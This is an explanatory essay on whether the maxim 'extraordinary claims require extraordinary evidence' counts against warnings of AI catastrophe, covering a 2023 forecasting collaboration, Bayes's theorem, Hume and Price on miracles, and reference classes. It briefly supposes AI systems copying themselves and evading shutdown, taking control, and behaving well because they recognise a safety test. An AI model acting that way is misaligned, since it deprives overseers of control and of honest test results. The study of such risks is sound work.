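# "Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence" and the Risk of AI Catastrophe

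## The maxim and its use against claims of AI catastrophe

The maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" means that the less likely a claim seems at the outset, the stronger the evidence for it must be. The American astronomer Carl Sagan made it famous in 1979, in a discussion of levitation, astral projection and visits by alien spacecraft, and many people call it the Sagan standard. In recent years, critics have used it against warnings of AI catastrophe, which here means AI causing human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity cannot recover. They argue that such a large claim needs more support than theory and thought experiments.

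Some people who warn of AI catastrophe accept the maxim but draw the opposite conclusion from the sceptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in spring 2023 with 11 sceptics, who thought AI catastrophe this century very unlikely, and 11 concerned participants, who thought it likely enough to be a leading worry. Both groups agreed with the maxim, the paper reports, but "they disagree about which claims are extraordinary". The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI would kill everyone, since humanity has been around for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary to claim that humanity would go on surviving alongside machines smarter than itself.

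That sentence is the researchers' interpretation of two months of forum posts and calls, and nobody polled the participants on the maxim. Still, it fits what the two groups wrote and forecast, and the details of the project show what underlies the disagreement.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

An adversarial collaboration is a study in which opponents first describe each other's views fairly, then agree on what findings would change their minds. This one followed a larger forecasting tournament in 2022, where AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions) disagreed widely about extinction from AI and barely persuaded each other. Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had not properly engaged with the arguments, so the Institute tried again with fewer participants and more time.

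Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic worked 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant worked 31. The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important one, and most of the sceptics attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. The organisers asked them to summarise each other's positions and then look for cruxes. In this project, a crux was a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the danger and would usually be known by 2030.

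All the participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million consecutive years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below one million. This definition is narrower than that of AI catastrophe above, because it excludes a future in which AI systems take control permanently but keep several billion people alive and fed. At least one concerned participant lowered their forecast during the project because they had moved some probability from catastrophe to AI "takeover".

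The median estimate of the chance rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants. Little of this change came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, and three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk, which had picked up after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Initial forecasts varied widely within each group, from one in a billion to 3% among the sceptics and from 4% to 65% among the concerned.

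Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists matched well. Both groups could say, for instance, that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and that the concerned group thought nobody knew how to make a powerful AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

The two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that human extinction by 2100 would require a long chain of unlikely events. The concerned group started from the history of species, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans came. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi called these two ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". A default-success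 forecaster treats survival as normal and multiplies the probabilities of all the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out. A default-failure forecaster multiplies the probabilities of all the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there are four such conditions, each with an even chance, the first method puts the probability of extinction at about 6% and the second puts it at about 94%. The arithmetic is the same, so the estimate depends almost entirely on which outcome the forecaster thinks needs special explanation.

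Such a starting estimate of how likely a claim is, made before counting the evidence under discussion, is called a prior probability, or prior. Rosenberg and colleagues explain the stalemate partly by the groups' different priors and by how little new evidence about what AI will do they gained from two months of reading each other's comments.

The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Most of these outcomes are milder than AI catastrophe, since the set included not only extinction but also a halving of the human population and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The groups still differed greatly on timing. The concerned group's medians were 35% for the years before 2100, 3% for the following century and 1% for the rest of the period up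 to 3023, while the sceptics' were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. (Medians of separate answers need not add up to the median total.) The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. But they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future only in 2450, against 2045 for the concerned group, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

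These answers narrow down what the sceptics found extraordinary. They accepted the idea of very capable AI and thought serious harm from it quite possible in the long run, but they doubted that harm so complete would come so soon. The completeness of the harm does not by itself explain the gap between the two groups. When the organisers asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, whether or not extinction followed, the median sceptic answered 1% and the median concerned participant 32%.

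### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. The table gives group medians for seven of these questions. For comparison, the sceptics started at a risk of 0.10% and the concerned group at 25%.

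| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1.0% | 25% | 25% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% | 30% | 28% |
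| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts accept an in-principle solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 5% | 0.05% | 12% | 10% |

Alignment research, which appears in two of the rows, is work on preventing misalignment. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend.

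The sceptics would respond to demonstrations. If METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group found that models could replicate and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. A theoretical solution to alignment would nearly eliminate the median concerned participant's worry but would not change the median sceptic's estimate. Each group said it would learn most from a change of view among people like themselves, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their estimate if those researchers became much less worried.

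The METR question brought opponents closer together than any other, but only slightly. In the project's example of a typical pair, the sceptic began at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%. A positive finding would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. A negative finding would narrow it to about 19. Weighted by how likely the two thought each result was, the expected reduction in the gap was roughly one point out of nearly 23, or about 5%. Most of the convergence in this project would come from the concerned group becoming less worried if dangerous abilities did not appear.

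A coherent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.1% therefore cannot also think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or above. A forecaster with a very low estimate must expect that strong contrary evidence will almost certainly never arrive. This is partly why it is hard to find a question with a good chance of changing a sceptic's mind.

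The study had 22 participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so the gap between the medians does not measure how opinion is distributed among experts or anyone else. All the sceptics came from the earlier tournament, where they had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and had stood out for the quality of their reasoning. The search for concerned participants began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Open Philanthropy staff also suggested reading for the sceptics. It is hard to say which way the different recruitment methods and the funder's involvement pushed the results.

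The numbers are also uncertain. Most earlier evidence on forecasting skill concerns geopolitical questions that settle within two years, and nobody has shown that people can forecast technology 77 years ahead. The conditional answers seem especially unreliable. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on a question about AI killing people in escalating incidents, the median participant said such incidents would raise the risk to 37%. After an hour on a version of the same question, their answer was 17%, below their starting estimate. The most reliable result is the qualitative finding that informed people who could state each other's arguments held roughly the same views after two months of debate.

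### Where the maxim comes from

Neither group was misusing the maxim by the standards of its history, because its best-known authors either left "extraordinary" undefined or tied it to cases unlike AI catastrophe. *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) traces the idea to seventeenth- and eighteenth-century disputes over miracles. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave it its classic form in 1748. He argued that testimony loses force in proportion to how unusual the reported event is, because the listener must weigh it against all experience to the contrary. His example was a piece of lead that stays in the air when someone lets go of it. Countless people have seen lead fall, so a few witnesses who report otherwise should not persuade anyone.

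The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace put the point in terms of probability in 1814. He considered an event extraordinary if it belonged to a class with very few members. If an urn holds a million balls, one black and the rest white, then a report that somebody drew the black one needs strong support. The example works only because Laplace tells us what is in the urn. Deming objects that in the empirical sciences we never know this. We don't know the equivalent for AI either, which is the mix of safe and fatal possible outcomes, and the two groups in the Institute's project disagreed about it.

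The modern wording developed among people investigating the paranormal. In a 1975 letter to *Parapsychology Review*, Marcello Truzzi wrote that an extraordinary claim requires "extraordinary proof". Three years later he explained that something is extraordinary when we do not expect it, and conceded that how surprised each of us is depends on our own experience and background. By that definition, the sceptics and the concerned group were both right about which claim was extraordinary, given their different expectations, so the maxim could not be used to decide between their views.

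Sagan replaced "proof" with "evidence" in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*, and his version became the standard one. He defined neither an extraordinary claim nor extraordinary evidence. He did not mean the maxim to close subjects down. In the same passage he wrote that "the extraordinary should certainly be pursued", and he organised scientific meetings on UFOs. Deming complains that people now use the maxim against anything outside the mainstream, and he would reserve "extraordinary" for claims that a mass of observation directly contradicts. He cites a dispute among geologists over whether a comet or asteroid struck North America about 12,900 years ago. Proponents had physical traces, including iridium and glass spherules in sediments of the right age, but critics still answered that the claim was extraordinary.

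Sagan also thought that the burden of proof should fall on those who make the proposals, an idea that often accompanies the maxim. The side that bears this burden must supply evidence, and loses if it supplies none. Bearing the burden of proof is easily confused with making a claim that has a low prior, but they are different. The prosecution in a criminal trial has to prove its case even if the defendant looks guilty from the first day. In Sagan's examples the distinction hardly mattered, since the person who believed in astral projection was making both the unlikely claim and the proposal. With AI, it is less obvious whether the proposal comes from the person who wants to stop the construction of machines smarter than humans or from the company that wants to build them.

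### The maxim against AI warnings

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the browser company Netscape and of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is among the best-known people to have used the maxim against AI warnings. He invoked it on the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2023, about two weeks after publishing an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World", and also complained that nobody can test the claim of catastrophe. He was still an optimist in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (2026), a conversation with Michael Malice, where he argued that many of the most common fears about technology come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity. Here he was explaining why people are afraid rather than applying the maxim, and people might have bad reasons for fearing something that is still likely to happen.

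People with a history in AI safety also raise this objection. The blogger daveshap joined the AI safety movement before ChatGPT existed. A couple of years after ChatGPT's release, daveshap published *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, an attack on "AI safety doomers". The post describes "AI will probably kill everyone" as an extraordinary claim with "a dearth of evidence".

A study of the podcast on which Andreessen spoke suggests what kind of evidence is missing. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to break down guests' arguments about AI into premises, which it sorted into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. On existential risk, it found 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. When it paired optimists with pessimists, the two sides disagreed about forecasts and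 causes, but rarely about current facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, but they differ on how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people will be able to recover from failures.

If that is right, asking for more evidence may not settle the dispute. Further facts about today's systems help only if they are relevant to how later systems will behave, and the two sides disagree about how they are relevant. The maxim can also easily be applied to claims of safety. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent machine to a perpetual motion machine, which implies that nobody should accept a promise of safety without extraordinary evidence.

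Koçak and colleagues also found that pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 on average against 5.47. They suggest that pessimists on the podcast may have argued at greater length because they felt the burden of proof was on them. The difference is small, and the method is weakened by the fact that in 76% of cases the language models had to supply at least one premise the speaker never stated. The guests of a single podcast are also not a sample of the whole debate. But the study's main finding agrees with that of the Institute's project, which used a quite different method. Both found that people disagree about AI catastrophe because they expect different things to happen, and hardly at all because they value different things.

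### Three claims that the maxim is aimed at

People who use the maxim against AI warnings may be disputing different claims: that catastrophe will happen, that it has a probability of a few per cent, or that it deserves precaution. These claims need different amounts and kinds of support.

The boldest of these claims, and the one daveshap quotes, is that catastrophe will happen or probably will. Some people do believe this, and the highest forecast in the Institute's concerned group was 65%. But the group's median forecast was 25%, so the typical concerned participant thought humanity would probably get through the century without an existential catastrophe. Evidence far too weak to show that AI will probably kill everyone could still support a forecast of 25% or 5%. An argument against the boldest claim therefore doesn't rebut what most of the concerned group believed.

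The claim that catastrophe has a probability of some per cent is about odds, and a century without catastrophe would not refute it. Critics tend to attack the number itself. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concedes that existential risks are bound to be somewhat speculative, since by the time concrete evidence exists it may be too late. But it argues that governments have to set priorities, and that they do not worry much about alien invasions. This is a serious objection to treating 10% as a measurement, and it applies equally to 0.1%. A few of the Institute's sceptics acknowledged that their own low figures had this problem. One of them, with the alias Gus, called long-term forecasts of this kind "very unreliable".

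The claim that catastrophe deserves precaution is about what to do. It depends on the probability of catastrophe, but also on how much could be lost and the downsides of the precaution, so a person can reject the other two claims and still accept this one. Several of the sceptics did, although their group's median estimate of existential catastrophe was less than a hundredth of the other group's. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," Gus wrote. Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies, since both were far too high. A critic who cites the maxim against a particular precaution, such as mandatory testing or a pause in development, therefore can't rely on a low probability alone. The critic must also assume, or better still argue, that developers should be free to go ahead where the evidence is thin.

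## How much evidence an improbable claim needs

Probability theory can make the maxim precise, although *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) calls it "dangerously poorly-defined". An extraordinary claim is one with a very low prior probability, and extraordinary evidence is far more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes's theorem combines the prior with the evidence to give the claim's updated probability.

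### Bayes's theorem in odds form

The theorem is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999. In this form the theorem is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are a person's odds before counting the new evidence, and the posterior odds are those afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates it with medical tests. If a test comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 9% of healthy ones, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10. That result multiplies the odds of disease by 10, whether the disease is rare or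 common.

Statisticians often count a likelihood ratio of 10 as strong evidence, but it raises a probability of 0.1% to only about 1%. This is the sense in which extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. For example, *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) notes that physicists would want extremely strong data before accepting that colliding protons had violated the conservation of energy, because their prior for that is so low.

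The same arithmetic applies to AI catastrophe. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project started at a probability of 0.1%. The table shows how strong the evidence must be to raise that estimate to various higher levels.

| Estimate after the evidence | Posterior odds | Likelihood ratio needed, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | about 10 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | about 53 |
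| 10% | 1 to 9 | about 110 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | about 250 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | about 1,000 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | about 9,000 |

The median concerned participant ended the project at 20%. Moving someone from the other group's 0.1% to 20% would take evidence that favors catastrophe by about 250 to 1, and moving someone from 20% to 0.1% would take equally strong evidence against it.

The likelihood ratio can be very high only if the evidence would be very unlikely were the claim false. Suppose an alarming test result has a 50% chance of appearing if AI will cause a catastrophe. For the ratio to reach 250, the same result must have only a 0.2% chance of appearing if things will go well. Raising the 50% to 100% would only double the ratio. So when someone presents a worrying fact about AI, we should ask how often we would see such facts if AI were going to turn out fine.

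Evidence can also be real without being sufficient. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a probability of 0.1% to about 0.3%. A sceptic may reasonably remain unconvinced, but the finding still counts when combined with later ones. Critics who say there is no evidence for AI catastrophe often seem to mean that there isn't enough.

### Many weak pieces of evidence

Several ordinary pieces of evidence can together produce a ratio of 250, because the ratios of independent pieces multiply. Five pieces at 3 to 1 give 243, which raises a probability of 0.1% to just under 20%, and two more would raise it to 69%. *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors* (2022) proposes measuring evidence in units that correspond to modest independent studies, each with a ratio of about 3.73. On this scale, a ratio of 250 equals a little over four studies, and a ratio of 1,000 a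 little over five.

The English mathematician Charles Babbage used this property of evidence against Hume in 1838. As the philosopher of science John Earman explains in *Hume's Abject Failure*, enough independent witnesses can make any event credible if its prior probability is above zero and each witness is more likely to report the event when it happens than when it doesn't. Even unreliable witnesses can meet this condition. Suppose each would report a miracle 80% of the time if it had happened and 60% of the time if it had not. Each report would multiply the odds of the miracle by only 1.33, but 24 independent reports would raise its probability from 0.1% to about 50%.

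Pieces of evidence are "independent" here if, whether we assume the claim is true or assume it is false, learning about one does not change how likely we are to see the others. Earman needs this condition to explain why he does not believe in alien abductions, despite the many people who report them. He refuses to set the prior at zero, and he accepts Babbage's mathematics, but he thinks the witnesses tell similar stories about their captors because they have seen similar stories in the media.

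Evidence about AI often has the same problem. If five researchers give the same warning because they all found the same essay persuasive, their warnings together may triple the sceptic's odds of catastrophe, raising the probability from 0.1% to 0.3%. Five different arguments can also depend on one assumption, for instance that very capable AI systems will pursue long-term goals of their own.

Even a small doubt about a shared assumption greatly weakens the combined evidence from the arguments that rely on it. Suppose each of five arguments has a 75% chance of looking convincing if catastrophe is coming and a 25% chance if it isn't, which gives the ratio of 3 to 1. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is mistaken, and that the mistake makes the arguments as likely to look convincing if catastrophe isn't coming as if it is. The chance that all five look convincing is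 then about 24% if catastrophe is coming and 2.5% if it isn't. The combined ratio drops from 243 to slightly under 10, and the sceptic ends up giving catastrophe a 1% chance instead of 20%. More arguments from the same assumption could never push the ratio above 10. Someone who wanted to persuade this sceptic would do better to test the assumption or find an argument that doesn't rely on it.

Reassuring arguments also provide less evidence when they overlap. If ten essays all point out that people have wrongly feared new technologies before, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

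### Richard Price and the lottery report

A claim with a low prior does not always need spectacular evidence. Richard Price, a British moral philosopher and minister, made this point against Hume in 1767. Price had earlier prepared Bayes's essay for publication and written about half of the published text. *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018) argues that he took on this work partly to refute Hume on miracles.

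Hume advised readers to reject a report of a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the report to be false. Price replied that nobody treats ordinary news this way. Before a lottery is drawn, the odds against any particular result are enormous, yet we believe the first person who tells us the result. He imagined a newspaper that was right only two times in three and that reported uncommon events, such as a woman giving birth to triplets. He thought it would be absurd to reject all of these reports just because errors in the paper were more common than triplets.

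A modern version of the example has a lottery with ten million tickets and a newspaper that prints the wrong winning number 1% of the time. You hold one ticket, and the paper prints its number. You should be about 99% sure that you have won, although Hume's rule seems to tell you not to believe it, because a 1% chance of error is far greater than a one in ten million chance of winning. If your ticket won, the paper had a 99% chance of printing its number. If it lost, the paper printed your number by mistake, out of nearly ten million wrong ones, which has a probability of about one in a billion. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 990 million, more than enough to overcome the prior.

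This calculation assumes that the newspaper's mistakes are spread evenly over all the wrong numbers. Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, works through the case with 1,000 tickets and also gets 99%, because the size of the lottery cancels out. He suggests repairing Hume's rule so that we believe in an improbable event only if a false report of that very event would be even less probable. The newspaper's overall error rate doesn't measure this, because it counts false reports of every number.

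Price overstated his case, however. He thought that a witness with no motive to deceive is as reliable about improbable events as about anything else. Earman shows that this fails when there is only one way to be wrong. Imagine an urn with one white ball and 999 black ones, and a witness who mistakes the colour of a drawn ball one time in ten. If she reports a white ball, the chance that she is right is only 1 in 112, because she mistakes a black ball for white far more often than anyone draws the white one. If the same witness read out the winning number in a lottery with 1,000 tickets, and her mistakes were random, she would be right 90% of the time.

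Price did see that some reports are suspicious because of their content. He would readily believe that ticket 1,500 had come up first in a lottery, but he would hesitate if someone told him it was ticket 1. The two are equally likely to come up first, but people are more tempted to invent the second story, which makes it less credible. If half of the modern newspaper's mistakes came from a clerk who always printed her own number, a report that she had won would be true only about one time in 50,000.

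Reports like the honest lottery result are common. Xu's *Strong evidence is common* gives the example of a stranger introducing himself. The chance that a stranger is called "Mark Xu" is perhaps one in a million, but once he says so, you would probably bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence shows that name. That implies a likelihood ratio of 20 million from a few words. One reader replied that a stranger who gave his name as Lee Kuan Yew, like the first prime minister of Singapore, would arouse suspicion. The reader borrowed the philosopher William MacAskill's distinction between claims that are merely unlikely and claims that are "fishy", meaning that we can easily think of reasons other than its truth why someone would make the claim.

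Another reader, Marcello Herreshoff, argued that huge ratios mostly occur when an improbable idea becomes worth considering, and much less often when an idea people already take seriously becomes nearly certain. For example, if one person in 1,000 carried a perfectly forged licence, checking licences could never make you more than 99.9% sure of anybody's name.

### Whether warnings about AI resemble the lottery report

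Expert warnings about AI mostly differ from the lottery report because the newspaper prints a number that someone has already drawn, whereas nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. The experts draw conclusions from present facts about how companies build AI systems, how the systems behave in tests and how quickly they improve. Their warnings are evidence only to the extent that those facts, or the experts' reading of them, would be different if AI were going to turn out safe.

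The question is also closer to Earman's urn than to a lottery, since it has only two possible answers and a mistaken expert doesn't have to pick one particular wrong answer out of millions. And the claim is fishy in MacAskill's sense, because people enjoy frightening stories and a group of friends can talk itself into one. *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* (2023) expresses unease about "the social pressure in my particular social bubble". Such pressure would produce warnings whether or not they were true, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

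The reassurances are no stronger as evidence. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's post, describes asking someone whether they are evil. The answer "no" has a likelihood ratio below 2, because evil people would give it too. A company's announcement that the AI systems it sells are safe is weak evidence for the same reason.

Expert warnings alone therefore seem unlikely to supply a ratio of 250. If informed people would be three times as likely to worry in a dangerous world as in a safe one, the first warning has a ratio of 3. Later warnings add much less if they come from people who have read the same books and talk to each other. Test results are more promising, because evaluators can sometimes say how often a safe system would fail a given test. The Institute's median sceptic would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1% on learning that AI models could copy themselves and evade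 shutdown, which implies a ratio of about 10 for that finding.

Arguments are harder to fit into the formula, because an argument may contain no new observation. It can still change a reasonable person's mind by pointing out a route to catastrophe that they had overlooked. Bayes's theorem assumes that the person has already thought of every possibility and given each its proper weight, and nobody has done that for AI. So someone may hear a good argument, conclude that their 0.1% was a mistake and move to 5% without observing anything new. The sceptic can fairly reply that people also construct clever arguments for false conclusions, so the existence of a convincing argument may be evidence with only a modest likelihood ratio. In practice, it matters a great deal whether the argument predicts something that evaluators can check.

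### Evidence for an event and evidence for a probability

Someone who starts at 0.1% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 110 to reach a 10% chance of AI catastrophe, and 9,000 or more to reach near-certainty. The two conclusions also need different kinds of evidence. A doctor can tell a patient that a lump has a 10% chance of being cancer without having seen any cancer in it, because about one in ten such lumps turns out to be malignant. Rejecting that estimate because the biopsy isn't back yet would be a mistake, since the estimate is the reason for doing the biopsy.

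The doctor has records of earlier patients, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have nothing comparable. Their 10% reflects how they weigh the considerations on each side. They should explain why the figure is not 1% or 0.01%, but they don't have to prove that the catastrophe will occur.

A 0.1% forecast of AI catastrophe needs support too. A forecaster who uses the figure consistently expects only one in every thousand claims of this kind to come true, and somebody who started at 10% would need evidence favouring safety by about 110 to 1 to reach 0.1%. According to *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023), a paper on the statistics of searches for life on other planets, a large body of earlier data can justify a strong prior. Physicists have such data for the conservation of energy, but nobody has it for machines more capable than humans.

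Doubt about one's own reasoning also tends to push very low forecasts up. Suppose a sceptic is 95% sure of an analysis that puts the risk at 0.1%, and thinks the risk is 10% if the analysis is wrong. The overall estimate is then about 0.6%, most of which comes from the possibility of error. A commenter on the forum post *AI Doom and David Hume* similarly argues that people should widen their error bars, and that most estimates below 0.5% are therefore overconfident. But the sceptic may not accept the 10% figure. If they think the risk is only 0.2% even if the analysis is wrong, the overall estimate stays at about 0.1%.

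A low probability can be a modest claim. You don't need any special insight to give one lottery ticket among ten million a one-in-ten-million chance of winning. Forecasters who treat survival as the default see AI catastrophe as a similarly specific outcome. *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* treats a large catastrophe and the human extinction that might follow as two steps, each needing its own probability. On that view, 0.1% is a modest forecast, but someone who expects disaster by default would consider it very confident.

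### What the formula leaves open

People can use Bayes's theorem to revise a prior, but they have to get the prior from somewhere else. Suppose one person starts with a 0.1% probability of catastrophe and another with 20%, and they agree that a new finding has a likelihood ratio of 250. The first moves to 20% and the second to 98%. Both have applied the theorem correctly, and they still disagree about whether catastrophe is likely.

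The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists often design experiments so that everyone can agree how probable each result would be under each hypothesis. Any remaining dispute is then about priors, and enough data will usually shrink it. But in the dispute about AI, the two sides also disagree about how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. A model that behaves well in a safety test may reassure one person, while another suspects that it recognised the test.

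*Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1* defends the maxim in the debate between atheists and theists. It accepts, as Truzzi did, that what counts as extraordinary varies from person to person, and suggests that both sides list the background beliefs from which they get their priors. For AI, such a list would include beliefs about how readily past technologies escaped human control and how closely a machine smarter than its makers resembles any of them.

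Sagan did not think that a prior could settle a question about which people knew so little. Wright (2021), in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, quotes a petition that Sagan and 72 other scientists signed in support of looking for signals from other civilisations. Some of them expected the search to fail, but they still agreed that "No a priori arguments on this subject can be compelling" and that astronomers should search. Astronomers can do that safely, but people can't safely wait to see whether AI destroys humanity, so they have to take their priors from whatever past cases seem most similar.

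## Judging the claim by precedent

No technology has ever wiped out humanity, and humans have survived about 300,000 years of other dangers. Many sceptics think this record is enough to make AI catastrophe an extraordinary claim. But to get a prior from the record, a forecaster has to decide which run of survivals to count and how to turn it into a probability.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace supplied the best-known method. If an event has happened s times in n trials and we know nothing else about it, his rule of succession gives the probability that it will happen in the next trial:

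(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule follows from Bayes's theorem if the event has a fixed but unknown rate and every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely before the first trial. Each trial shifts weight towards the rates that fit the results, and the formula gives the weighted average of all the rates. The result is the same as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't, and then taking the observed frequency. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Someone who knew only that the sun had risen on each of the last 1,000 days would put the chance of its failing to rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,002.

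Suppose we count 100 major technologies, none of which caused human extinction. The rule gives a chance of 1 in 102, or about 1%, that the next one will. If we count centuries instead, humans have survived about 3,000 of them, and the rule gives about 0.03% for the next century.

These figures are further apart than they look, because a century brings many technologies. After n trials without the event, the chance that it happens at least once in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1). If the next century brings 20 major technologies, the record of technologies gives a 17% chance that one of them kills everyone, about 500 times the figure from the record of centuries.

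Hardly anyone would accept the 17%. The rule is meant for people who know nothing about the trials, so it starts with an even chance that the first technology would destroy humanity. After n trials without a catastrophe, the estimate falls only to roughly 1/n. The 1% figure therefore shows only that 100 clean cases can't by themselves justify a much lower estimate, not that technology is dangerous. To reach the median sceptic's 0.1%, a forecaster would need nearly 1,000 clean cases, or some knowledge of how the technologies work, such as that a sewing machine has no way to kill everyone.

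### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster groups with a new case. The table applies the rule of succession to four classes that people might use for AI. The number of centuries is close to a measurement, but the other counts are round numbers for illustration.

| Reference class | Past cases | Times the bad outcome happened | Estimate for the next case |
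|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries of human existence | 3,000 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Major technologies | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Technologies with a plausible way to kill everyone | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Arrivals of a much more capable species | 10 | 4 | 42% |

Every event belongs to many classes, and the rule provides no way to choose among them. An insurer has this problem with a young driver, who belongs to the classes of all drivers, drivers under 25 and people with red cars. The insurer can use thousands of claims to check which class predicts them best, but nobody can do that for human extinction.

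A narrower class contains cases that are more alike, but fewer of them. The class of major technologies is fairly large, but most of its members could never have killed everyone, so we learn little about AI from the fact that they didn't. If we keep only those that perhaps could have, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, so few cases remain that the 20% comes almost entirely from the rule's starting assumption.

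The class of species, which the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project started from, also has weaknesses. People choose how to build AI systems and can test them first, but mammoths had no such control over the humans who hunted them. The share of bad outcomes also depends on which encounters we count. Rats and pigeons do well around humans, but a list of famous extinctions leaves them out. Still, unlike the other classes, this one includes encounters with something much more capable, which humans did not face in any of the 3,000 centuries.

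A forecaster who is unsure which class is right can give some weight to each. Putting 99% of the weight on the record of centuries and 1% on the record of species gives an overall estimate of about 0.45%, nearly all of it from the species. Putting 10% on the species raises the estimate to about 4%. A forecaster would need to put almost half the weight on the species to reach the concerned group's final median of 20%, and about 0.2% to reach the sceptics' 0.12%. The estimate depends much more on these weights than on the exact counts in the table, and forecasters have no formula for choosing the weights.

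### Why survivors see a clean record

People can only look back on a history they survived, which makes that history an unreliable guide to the risk of human extinction. Relying on it is like estimating the danger of Russian roulette only from the accounts of surviving players.

Imagine 1,000 planets with inhabitants like us, where the chance of extinction is 0.1% per century. After 3,000 centuries, about 50 of these planets would still be inhabited. On another 1,000 planets, where the chance is only 0.001% per century, about 970 would be. Historians on all 1,020 surviving planets would report that their species had never gone extinct. Given that someone is there to look, a clean record is certain on either kind of planet, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the historians can't use it to work out which kind they live on.

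Philosophers disagree about whether we should take that for granted. A historian who counted her own existence as evidence would reason that far more people exist on the safe planets, and would put the odds at about 19 to 1 in favor of being on one.

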